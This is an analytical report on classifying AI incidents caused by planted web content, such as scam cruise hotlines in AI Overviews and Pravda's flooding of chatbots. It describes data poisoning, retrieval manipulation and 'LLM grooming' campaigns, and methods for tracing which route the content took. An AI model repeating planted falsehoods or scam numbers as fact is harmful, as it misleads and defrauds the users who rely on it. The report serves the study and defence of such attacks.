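# Assigning lifecycle stage and causal agent to AI failures caused by manipulated web content

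## How planted web content becomes an AI incident

In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, searched Google for a cruise line's customer service number and called the one an AI-generated summary highlighted. A scammer answered, and Rivlin gave him his credit card details. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the case. The Post's reporter then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines.

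Rivlin's call is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system plays some part in alleged harm or near harm. Several organisations keep public databases of such incidents and categorise them so that companies, researchers and regulators can count and compare them. One category is the lifecycle stage, the phase of an AI system's life to which a failure belongs, such as training or use after release. Another is the causal agent, the person, organisation or system recorded as the main cause. Planted web content makes both hard to assign because the false number passed through several people and systems between the scammer who posted it and the man who dialled it.

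### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Web content can get into its answers by two routes. On the training route, the content helps set the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. On the retrieval route, the already trained model receives the content while answering, through a search or a visit to a page.

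Both routes start with a content supplier, meaning whoever wrote or published the material. In the hotline scams, the suppliers are criminals who post their own phone number on review sites and message boards and claim it is a company's. But a supplier need not be hostile. Someone might post a friend's number as a prank, or copy the number of an office that closed years ago, and the AI system would receive much the same text.

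Hostile suppliers sometimes publish large amounts of web content so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat its claims, a practice called LLM grooming. Poor content also does more damage in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that bad sources dominate search results. Google's spokesman told The Washington Post that the company was still working on "rarer queries like these", which suggests something like a data void, although Royal Caribbean does publish its real number on its websites, apps and invoices.

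On the training route, the page next passes to the operator of a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. Some developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects content that may go into training, and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Others rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages.

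Developers, the organisations that build AI systems, rarely train on such an archive raw. They or third parties filter it first. Google made the C4 dataset this way in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot, and the AI company Hugging Face made FineWeb in 2024. The developer then chooses its datasets and trains the model. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Common Crawl's role in more recent models is less clear. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes the archive as central to most AI training, but notes how opaque the make-up of training data has become.

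A planted page can drop out at any point along this route. The crawler may never visit it, a filter may remove it, or it may have no detectable effect on a model trained on billions of other pages. Once the page is in the crawl archive or the training data, deleting the original does little, because Common Crawl's raw files do not change after they are written and a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

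The retrieval route is shorter. A search crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot or Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, collects the page, and the crawler's operator adds it to a search index, a catalogue that lets software find relevant pages quickly. When a user asks a question, the system selects pages from the index and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The system may also skip the index and open a page directly when the user asks. OpenAI uses a separate agent, ChatGPT-User, for these live visits, and Anthropic uses Claude-User.

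OpenAI's statement to the Washington Post about the cruise number fits this second route. The company said that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced seemed to be gone, and that its information can take time to update "after abusive content is removed at the source." Deleting a page works here after a delay, without any retraining.

The supplier often posts on a site that someone else owns. The site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and can set different rules for the two routes. For example, a forum can allow OpenAI's search crawler but disallow its training crawler. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a general "no AI training" signal on sites whose robots.txt does not name ClaudeBot. OpenAI warns, however, that robots.txt rules may not apply when a user's request triggers a live visit.

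So the same false post may be unavailable for training but available for search. It may also take both routes, since OpenAI may use the results of one crawl for both purposes if a site allows both of its crawlers. A crawler's visit in a site's logs is therefore not enough to determine which route the content took, and anyone assigning a stage will need other evidence.

The last parties involved are the deployer, who puts the AI system to use, and the user, who reads the answer and acts on it. For AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with some search results, Google is the developer, the deployer and the keeper of the index. A travel agency that puts another company's chatbot on its website is only a deployer. The AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, defines deployers more broadly to include attackers, so its entry on the cruise case, *Incident 1187*, lists Google and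 OpenAI as developers and the scammers as deployers. In this literature, the "data ecosystem" is all the pages, archives, indexes and datasets along both routes, together with the people who write and maintain them.

Planted web content can cause an incident without any malfunction, because a search tool that accurately summarises the pages it finds will also accurately summarise a false one. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) offer editors three ways of looking at an event: as misuse, where a person intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm; as failure, where a system does something contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations; and as a security problem, where an attacker exploits a vulnerability. They add that these overlap, and that misuse can occur with a tool that functions as designed. The cruise case can be seen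 as misuse because the scammers exploited the system on purpose, as failure because a customer could reasonably expect a real number, and as a security problem because anyone with a forum account could exploit the weakness that let the false one through.

### How reports become records, and records become codes

An incident database collects public accounts of harm involving AI, partly to help others prevent similar harm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) name cybersecurity's shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities as one model for the AI Incident Database. People in the field often refer to four collections, which differ considerably in who compiles them.

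Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, from reports, meaning news articles, court filings and other source documents. An editor who receives a report adds it to the existing record of the event or, if there is none, opens a new record with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The record boundary is the choice of which event a record covers, such as a whole campaign or one victim's loss. An event qualifies only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, a condition Atherton and McGregor call a but-for test. The system need not be the only or dominant cause. The editors do not rule on the truth of every claim, so they often use "allegedly" and "reportedly" in their records.

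The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, automates most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI. Language models then classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or an unrelated event, and another model writes the title, summary and categories from three of the articles. An event counts as an incident only if harm occurred, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This is a problem for planted content, which may take time to discover.

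MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports, about 1,600 incidents, from the AI Incident Database. A firm called Arcola AI runs them through its processing pipeline, in which a language model assigns the categories. The tracker's makers had spot-checked the results but not completed a systematic validation, and they ask readers to treat the trends as indicative. The fourth collection is the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open, public interest initiative. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and potential as well as actual harm.

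To turn incident records into data that can be counted, a person or a language model codes them, assigning each incident to the categories of a classification scheme. A scheme, or taxonomy, is a set of fields with permitted values for each. Two coders may read the same record differently, and researchers often measure how far they agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Coders usually rely on secondhand accounts. The record of the cruise case rests on a single newspaper article, and neither contains Google's search logs. Paeth and colleagues regard such uncertainty as unavoidable in incident reporting, and it affects causes and technical details as well as the extent of harm.

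### Schemes for causes and schemes for harms

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the main schemes for classifying AI incidents into those that cover why an incident occurred and those that cover what harm it did. The AI Incident Database hosts both kinds, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

One harm scheme, the AI Harm Taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The two best-known cause schemes are Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) and the Causal Taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository. GMF covers what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and coders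 mark each label as known or potential. The Causal Taxonomy covers the responsible entity, the intent and the timing. It was designed to classify risks, but the MIT tracker has since applied it to incidents that have already happened.

When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had CSET codes and 188 had GMF codes. The MIT codes cover many more incidents because machines assign them.

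Schemes that classify causes and schemes that classify harms also overlap. Sidhu and colleagues treat MIT's other scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, as a classification of harms, but its seven domains include "malicious actors & misuse" and "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which sound much more like causes than harms. A planted phone number could go under either of those domains or under misinformation. Because the domains mix causes and harms, their counts are not a tally of harms alone.

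Two scams show what is lost when incidents are classified only by harm. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) covers the same kind of trick that caught Rivlin. The entry lists the harm as economic, the victims as consumers and the system's task as content generation, but has no field for a stage or a causal agent. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes a case in which a man found a supposed Facebook support number through an ordinary Google search and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot wrongly confirmed that it was. Willison calls this a total hallucination, meaning that the model made up the answer. Harm codes alone would classify both cases as consumers losing money to a fake hotline. But in Willison's account, the chatbot got the number from the man and not from the web, so cleaning up forums and review sites would not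 have stopped the model from making up its confirmation.

Cause schemes can in principle tell such cases apart, but most allow only one stage and one main cause. In its pilot study of automated coding, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) required the models to select a single category within each taxonomy. It suggests that future work could score the relevance of every category instead.

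Failures that start with planted content tend to have several stages and several causes. In the cruise case, scammers posted the number after Google and OpenAI had released their products, and the index picked it up later still. But showing AI summaries for phone number searches at all, which the search consultant Lily Ray criticised in The Washington Post, was a product design choice. People close to the case also disagreed about who was to blame. Rivlin mostly blamed the crooks and himself. The reporter largely blamed Google, as did two experts on its search engine, because the company already holds vetted business information and could have used only that. Atherton and McGregor allow for responsibility spread across developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users, but a coder with a single field for the causal agent has to choose one.

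## Choosing the event to code: published records compared

An editor has to decide what an incident is before a coder can name its main cause. With planted web content, the editor's decision often determines which cause the coder names. Coders tend to name the AI system if the record is about chatbots that repeated false stories, and the people who planted the stories if the record is about them, even when much of the evidence is the same.

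### Three records and their codes

Two records in the AI Incident Database are similar enough to compare well. The first, *Incident 734*, covers an audit published in June 2024 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites for reliability. NewsGuard put 570 prompts to ten chatbots, and about a third of the answers repeated false stories from a network of fake local news sites. The record attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, an American working from Moscow.

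The AI Incident Database's *Incident 968* covers a campaign by Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes pro-Kremlin falsehoods in bulk. Its evidence includes another NewsGuard audit, from March 2025, in which ten chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. The chatbots in the two records come from the same ten companies.

The third record, Incident 1187, covers the cruise hotline scam. It includes both Alex Rivlin's loss and the reporter's discovery that the same number appeared under other cruise lines' names.

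The table shows the codes on the AI Incident Database's page for each record. Software assigned all the codes, using the two MIT schemes. MIT calls the causal agent "entity" and the lifecycle stage "timing". Each of the seven domains is divided into subdomains.

| | Incident 734 | Incident 968 | Incident 1187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event covered | An audit of ten chatbots | A propaganda campaign | A scam with one named victim |
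| Incident date | 18 June 2024 | 24 February 2022 | 15 August 2025 |
| Reports attached | 4 | 27 | 1 |
| Entity | AI | Human | No value shown |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | No value shown |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | No value shown |
| Domain | Misinformation | Malicious actors & misuse | Misinformation |
| Main subdomain | 3.1 False or misleading information | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 3.1 False or misleading information |
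| Additional subdomains | None shown | None shown | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| Date of the codes | 7 July 2026, unchanged on 1 December 2026 | 4 July 2026 | 6 December 2026 |

Incidents 734 and 968 have opposite values for entity and intent, probably because one record describes what chatbots did in a test and the other describes what propagandists did over several years. The people behind the content do not explain the difference, since Dougan's fake local newspapers were as deliberate as Pravda's articles.

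MIT's definitions make this kind of result likely. The entity field records which entity "is presented as the main cause of the risk", according to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, so the code depends on how the source text describes the event. The classifier described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* takes that text from the raw reports an editor has attached to the record. All four reports on incident 734 have headlines about chatbots or AI models, such as "Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda". Incident 968 has 27 reports, and the four from 2024 are about Russian disinformation aimed at ordinary readers and at newsrooms.

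The fields that a human editor fills in differ in the same direction. Record 734 lists the ten AI companies as both developers and deployers, and Dougan as another deployer. Record 968 lists the same companies only as developers, and the deployers are the Pravda network, the Russian government, Dougan and other propagandists. The same editor, Daniel Atherton, handled both records. The human's tags and the software's codes both changed with the event, but two records cannot show how often the choice of event has this effect, and the software might code either record differently on another run.

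A coder can reduce the problem by writing one sentence describing who did what, to whom, and between which dates before looking at the cause fields. If one coder writes "Pravda published millions of articles to influence chatbots" and another writes "ten chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in a test", they will probably disagree about the cause, and refining the cause field will not help.

The choice of event also affects the incident's date. Incident 968 is dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which the editor describes in a note as a reasonable approximation for the start of the wider network. That is nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A record of the March 2025 audit alone would be dated three years later, so the editor's choice changes where the incident appears on a chart of incidents by year.

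Incident 968 also contains two accounts of how the falsehoods reached the chatbots. The editor writes in the description that the campaign manipulates training data, but the attached NewsGuard report refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which points to retrieval. NewsGuard's own wording was not entirely consistent. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes it as saying that the network was flooding "search results and web crawlers", which could cover both training and retrieval. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* then described the finding as one about training data.

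The post-deployment code fits retrieval better, because MIT uses pre-deployment for risks that arise before a system is fully developed and in use. Someone who read only the description could reasonably have chosen pre-deployment. As of July 2026, 958 of the 988 incidents with a timing value were coded post-deployment, so the code is weak evidence for either route.

### Why Incident 1187 has no causal codes

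The missing values for incident 1187 probably result from a change of software, although neither the AI Incident Database nor MIT seems to have published a reason. On 26 July 2026 the database had entity, timing and intent values for 988 incidents each. The identical totals suggest that one batch of machine coding produced all three. Incidents 734 and 968 have these values, and their pages refer to 23 subdomains.

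The page for 1187 has a newer format. It refers to 24 subdomains, allows additional ones, and gives the version of the classifier's instructions as "aiid.v2". That label was already there on 27 August 2026, and the AI Incident Database's Japanese page for 1187 shows the same codes as the English one. The database's *List of taxonomies* still included entity, timing and intent on 5 September, so it had not abandoned the causal fields. The most likely explanation is that the original tool, which Simon Mylius built as a proof of concept, coded causes for roughly the first thousand records, and that the newer classifier publishes only domains and subdomains.

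The page lists the classification of incident 1187 as revision 2, so the software has coded this incident before, and the first version may have included a cause that the second omits. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the incident tracker on MIT's website also classifies incidents by cause, and it may hold values for 1187 that the AI Incident Database does not display. Anyone who analyses the database's codes should therefore treat the blanks as missing data. MIT's schemes have a separate value, "Other", for causes that are unclear or are neither human nor AI.

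The two formats will probably coexist for a while. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced that it would reclassify every report in the AI Incident Database with a newer model and revised instructions. On 1 December the database's Japanese page for incident 734 still had the old format and codes, so a dataset taken from the site that day would have mixed old and new codes.

The subdomains of record 1187 do give some information about cause. MIT's definition of 3.1 covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread" false information, while 4.3 covers people who use AI to gain an advantage, for instance by fraud. By making 3.1 the main subdomain, the classifier put the AI system ahead of the scammers. That suits a record whose title begins with Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT. For a record of the scammers' whole operation, with numbers planted for several cruise lines, 4.3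 would be a more natural main subdomain.

The size of the harm is also less clear than the record suggests. The record lists $768 in fraudulent charges. The Washington Post reports that Rivlin agreed to pay $768 for what he believed was a shuttle booking and found two bogus charges on his card the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed. Those charges may or may not have included the $768.

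### The OECD's entries on the same events

The OECD's monitor has no field for the causal agent, but each entry has a machine-written paragraph explaining why the event counts as an incident or hazard, and these paragraphs often imply a cause. OECD's *Russian Propaganda Infiltrates Major AI Chatbots* is about the Pravda network, like Incident 968, but the event it records is the NewsGuard audit. Its explanation describes the AI systems' outputs as "directly responsible for spreading these falsehoods". With an event boundary like that of Incident 734, the Pravda material is therefore attributed to the same sort of cause as 734. This is better evidence that the boundary influences the attributed cause than the comparison of 734 and 968 alone, because the OECD entry and 968 involve the same propagandists.

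The entry also shows that a summary can easily make an event sound larger than it was. It states that about 33% of chatbot outputs "now reflect false narratives", which sounds like a third of everything chatbots write. The explanation further down correctly limits the figure to the cases tested.

Two OECD entries cover the fake hotlines. The entry on scam phone numbers in AI Overviews combines several victims into one event, and the OECD's explanation relies on a direct link between the system's outputs and the financial loss. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) combines the scam with a different problem, the loss of visitors that publishers blame on AI Overviews. In this entry, scammers "maliciously manipulated" the outputs of Google's and OpenAI's systems.

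No single causal agent would be right for that second entry. Google's decision to show summaries might explain the publishers' losses, but the fraud also depended on scammers. The monitor builds entries from clusters of news stories, so an entry can combine events that were only reported together. A coder using OECD data should split such an entry before assigning any cause and check whether another entry already covers one of the parts.

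### Incident, issue or campaign

By 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no harmful event. In response, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed separating incidents, in which harm or near harm has occurred, from issues, in which there is only a risk of harm. It also introduced the "variant", an incident much like one already on record, because some AI systems produce a great many similar incidents.

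The second version of the editors' guide by Atherton and McGregor, dated 1 October 2026, turns these distinctions into detailed rules. An incident needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped bring it about, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stops a victim's payment to a scammer. A fake hotline number in an AI summary would therefore not normally be an incident until someone acted on it.

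Incident 1187 meets this standard because Rivlin called the number and gave his card details. It probably meets the but-for test too, though less clearly. Rivlin said he called the number that AI Overviews highlighted. He might have found the same number in ordinary Google results, where scammers were placing fake numbers long before AI summaries existed, but the test depends only on what would probably have happened.

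Later material does not always need a new record. If Rivlin sued Google, the lawsuit would be another report on Incident 1187. If another traveller lost money to a fake number in AI Overviews, that would be a separate event, which could be a variant if the system, causes and harm were similar enough.

Editors can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident when a source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Version 2 of the guide makes explicit that they can also keep a separate record of one event within the campaign if that event would be useful to find and has, for example, its own victim, date or consequence. They should link the two records and should not open a new one for every post or target. The cruise hotlines could have one record for the scammers' operation and another for Rivlin's loss. A coder would almost certainly name the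 scammers as the cause in the first record, but could reasonably name Google's system in the second.

Atherton and McGregor classify an aggregate study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. By default, they also exclude model errors that occur only in testing and have no consequences. Under these rules, an audit like 734 would probably not qualify as an incident on its own, because NewsGuard wrote the prompts and the record describes no member of the public who relied on an answer. The record lists Western democracies, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the Secret Service among the harmed parties, but 570 test prompts do not show harm to any of them.

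There is a case for keeping the audit as an incident, because the chatbots were in public use, the fake news sites were real, and ordinary users had probably received similar answers. Under the guide, exclusions are presumptions that a concrete event can overcome. But harm that has probably occurred to unidentified people is close to what the issue category is for. An editor today would more likely file the audit as an issue, or attach it as a report to Incident 701, which covers Dougan's activities.

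Incident 968 has a stronger case for inclusion because it describes a sustained operation with named operators. The guide covers influence campaigns in which AI materially helped to create, target or distribute deceptive content, and chatbots that repeat Pravda's claims are arguably distributing them. However, much of the evidence that AI was involved comes from an audit. Neither record is likely to be removed soon, because the guide applies by default to new and actively revised records, and editors are expected to handle any broad clean-up of old ones as a planned project.

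These rules could raise the share of planted-content incidents attributed to people without any change in how chatbots or propagandists behave. If an audit is reclassified as an issue, its "AI, unintentional" code is no longer counted among incidents, but the campaign behind the same answers still is, as "human, intentional".

### Further records of planted and misleading content

The same patterns appear in a wider set of six records. Three come from the OECD monitor's entries on planted content in 2026, and three from the AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews* page, which lists incidents involving that product and other incidents with entities in common. Two of the database's three records involve no planted content and are included for contrast. Six records chosen this way cannot show how common any code is.

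OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) is about a BBC journalist's experiment. Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not.

OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) covers an operation by the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin-linked organisation. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) covers how a Reddit group spread an invented story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and how DuckDuckGo's AI search repeated it as fact.

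| Record | Misleading content | Event covered | Published roles or implied cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, February 2026 | A journalist's invented blog post | A test of several AI systems | AI tools that spread false information |
| OECD, June 2026 | Thousands of fake websites and Wikipedia clones | A whole campaign | People who manipulated AI systems with fake content |
| OECD, June 2026 | Fake death reports from a Reddit group | False answers and the posts behind them | The chatbot's output, under the influence of poisoned data |
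| AI Incident Database, 1205 | False information about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk | Answers from several AI systems during news coverage | xAI and Perplexity as developers and deployers; pro-Kremlin actors as deployers |
| AI Incident Database, 967 | Amazon's AI-written summary of reviews of *Mein Kampf*; not planted | Google's search results repeating the summary | Amazon and Google as developers and deployers |
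| AI Incident Database, 1251 | A failed proposal for hunting rules; not planted | A hunter's citation and warnings from several states | Google as developer and deployer |

The OECD's only campaign record in this table attributes the event to people, while the entries about particular answers emphasise the AI system. The rabies entry calls the answer a hallucination, a term that fits poorly because the AI system only repeated a story that people had invented.

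Google's role also varies. It is listed as both developer and deployer in incidents 967 and 1251, where no hostile outsider supplied the content. In 1187, it is listed only as developer, and the scammers are the deployers. Yet Google chose to show AI summaries to the public in both 1187 and 1251. Editors can list both sides as deployers, as they did with AI companies and pro-Kremlin actors in incident 1205.

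None of the six involves satire. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a satire case from February 2025, when Google AI Overviews cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Under the editors' guide, that answer would be an issue or a product error if nobody acted on it. The hot dog experiment would probably be an issue for the same reason. Jokes and tests are therefore likely to be rarer among the AI Incident Database's incidents than among the false answers people receive.

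The choice of what to research also affects which incidents a database records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. None of the titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592 describes an AI system repeating false content that someone had planted on the web, although the OECD monitor added two entries on planted content in June alone. Atherton warns against reading such patterns as frequencies. For example, the batch contains a large group of incidents from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election media there led him to search back through the local press. A similar search for planted web content would probably also produce a cluster of incidents.

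## Establishing how the content reached the model

After choosing the event, a coder has to work out whether the false content reached the model through training or retrieval, because the lifecycle stage often depends on this. News reports are a poor guide, as the conflicting accounts in Incident 968 suggest. Meduza (2025) wrote that Pravda's articles "made their way into the bots' training data". But Meduza was describing a NewsGuard audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), in which analysts examined only the chatbots' answers.

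The content may instead have come from the user, as with the fake Facebook support number. NewsGuard's analysts asked chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he had not banned it and the app was never available in Ukraine. A question like that contains the false claim, so a chatbot can repeat it without any other source.

### Tests on the chatbot's answers

The sources an answer cites are the easiest evidence to collect. If the answer repeats a claim and links to a page that makes it, the system very probably retrieved that page while answering. Models sometimes invent web addresses, so the coder should check that the link works and that the page contains the claim. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot attributed a story about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump to "an article on Pravda EN dated February 20, 2025", which left little doubt that it had retrieved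 the article.

A link is weaker evidence about where a particular sentence came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. The absence of a link is even weaker evidence. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, describes how Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Two of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited no sources. A coder therefore cannot treat an answer without links as a sign that the content came from training data.

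Anyone can check citations, but only while the chatbot still gives the answer. For an older incident, the coder can check them only if the reporter saved the links.

A more direct test is to ask the same question several times with web search on and several times with it off. If the false claim appears only with search on, it came through retrieval. If it also appears with search off, it is probably in the model's weights, provided the question was neutral and did not contain the claim. Repetition matters because answers vary. GDI's researchers asked the French model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

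People who use a model through the developer's programming interface can usually control whether it searches the web, but ordinary chatbot users often cannot. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time someone codes an incident. Neither of the two best-known audits of the Pravda network compared answers with and without search. In one of them, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, the researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search, since that is how most people use the products. This made the test realistic, but the answers could have come from either training data or search.

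GDI's researchers ran something close to an on/off test by comparing 34 pairs of answers from Claude, with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, and these counts are too small to show a difference.

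Other sites may have carried the claims, so this does not show that they were in Claude's weights. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that this happened in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, when some chatbots no longer cited Pravda's sites but repeated Russian falsehoods from other propaganda outlets. Testing whether retrieval mattered requires switching off search altogether, because excluding a list of sites can only show whether a particular source mattered.

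Investigators can use dates to establish how content reached a model, even without access to the model. A claim that first appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, cannot have come from that data. The hot dog ranking is the clearest case, because chatbots repeated it too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on it.

The coder should use the date on which the claim first appeared anywhere, which may be much earlier than the cited page's date. Pravda's sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a Pravda article from 2025 may repeat a story from 2022. If the claim is older than the cutoff, both routes remain possible. The test also requires knowing which model answered, and many news reports say only "ChatGPT". Even a published cutoff can be approximate, since a developer may add newer material in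 later rounds of training.

### Tests on the training material

Anyone can search Common Crawl's public index to see whether the archive contains a planted page. A match shows that developers who use the archive could have trained on the page, but they may have filtered it out. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual open model, the model's developers removed sites under EU sanctions from their data and counted the Pravda network among them.

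*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages during 2023, but the researchers could not get a large Meta model with a December 2023 cutoff to reproduce any of the site's content. They also found that some archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, contained no article text, so a coder should open the archived copy and not rely on the index alone.

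A failed search proves little either, because outsiders cannot search what the AI companies' own crawlers have collected.

Text completion tests the model more directly. It requires a base model, one that has had the main training on web text but not the further training that turns it into a chatbot. A researcher enters the opening of a known article and lets the model continue. If the model reproduces a long passage almost word for word, that text was almost certainly in its training data.

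DFRLab's researchers found that Llama 3.1 405B Base, the Meta model from the Doppelgänger test, could complete a January 2023 article about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost verbatim. The article came from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced phone numbers from announcements by Glassbridge-linked firms. In hotline scam cases, a coder should therefore not assume that every fake number came through search, because a phone number can also come from a model's weights.

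Text completion has several limits. A base model that can recite an article may still reject the article's claims after its developer trains it to be a chatbot. A failed completion does not rule out that the model was trained on the article, because models learn from much text that they cannot recite. The result applies only to the model tested, and most large base models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are private.

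Researchers can sometimes work around this last problem when a phrase is common enough. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined studies of open training data, model-training experiments and audits of commercial chatbots. They concluded that government control of the media already influences models' output through their training data. Their summary for Good Authority reports that Chinese state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set based on Common Crawl. They also tested whether commercial models could recall frequently used phrases from the state-produced news.

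This is the best evidence so far that the training route affects political answers, but it concerns national media systems that have produced enormous amounts of text over many years. A network that began in 2022 and publishes on sites with few readers might have a similar but smaller effect, or no detectable effect.

Only the developer can check directly how the content reached the model, by searching its training data and retrieval logs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that almost a fifth of the chatbot answers it examined cited Russian state-attributed sources. However, it considered assessing whether LLM grooming was happening on a large scale impossible because researchers have so little access to data.

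### Grooming or data voids

For the March 2025 audit, NewsGuard's analysts chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Answers that repeated the claim but advised caution counted as repeats.

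The audit's 33% is the share of chatbot answers that repeated a false claim Pravda had also published. It is often taken as a measure of Pravda's influence, but the citations do not support that reading. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda stories that made false claims, while about 151 repeated one, so at least 95 of the repeats had no such link. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that do not cite sources. Others may have drawn on different websites or the model's weights, or agreed with a leading question.

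In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned well-known false claims, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

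None of the questions about well-known claims produced a Pravda citation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. Because the citations appeared almost only where reliable coverage was scarce, they conclude that data voids explain the results better. They doubt that Pravda was targeting these gaps, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their sample was small, though, and 28 of the 34 citations came from Copilot, so the pattern may partly reflect how one product searches.

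They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair, because NewsGuard counted cautious repetition as misinformation but had a separate category for answers that refuted the claim.

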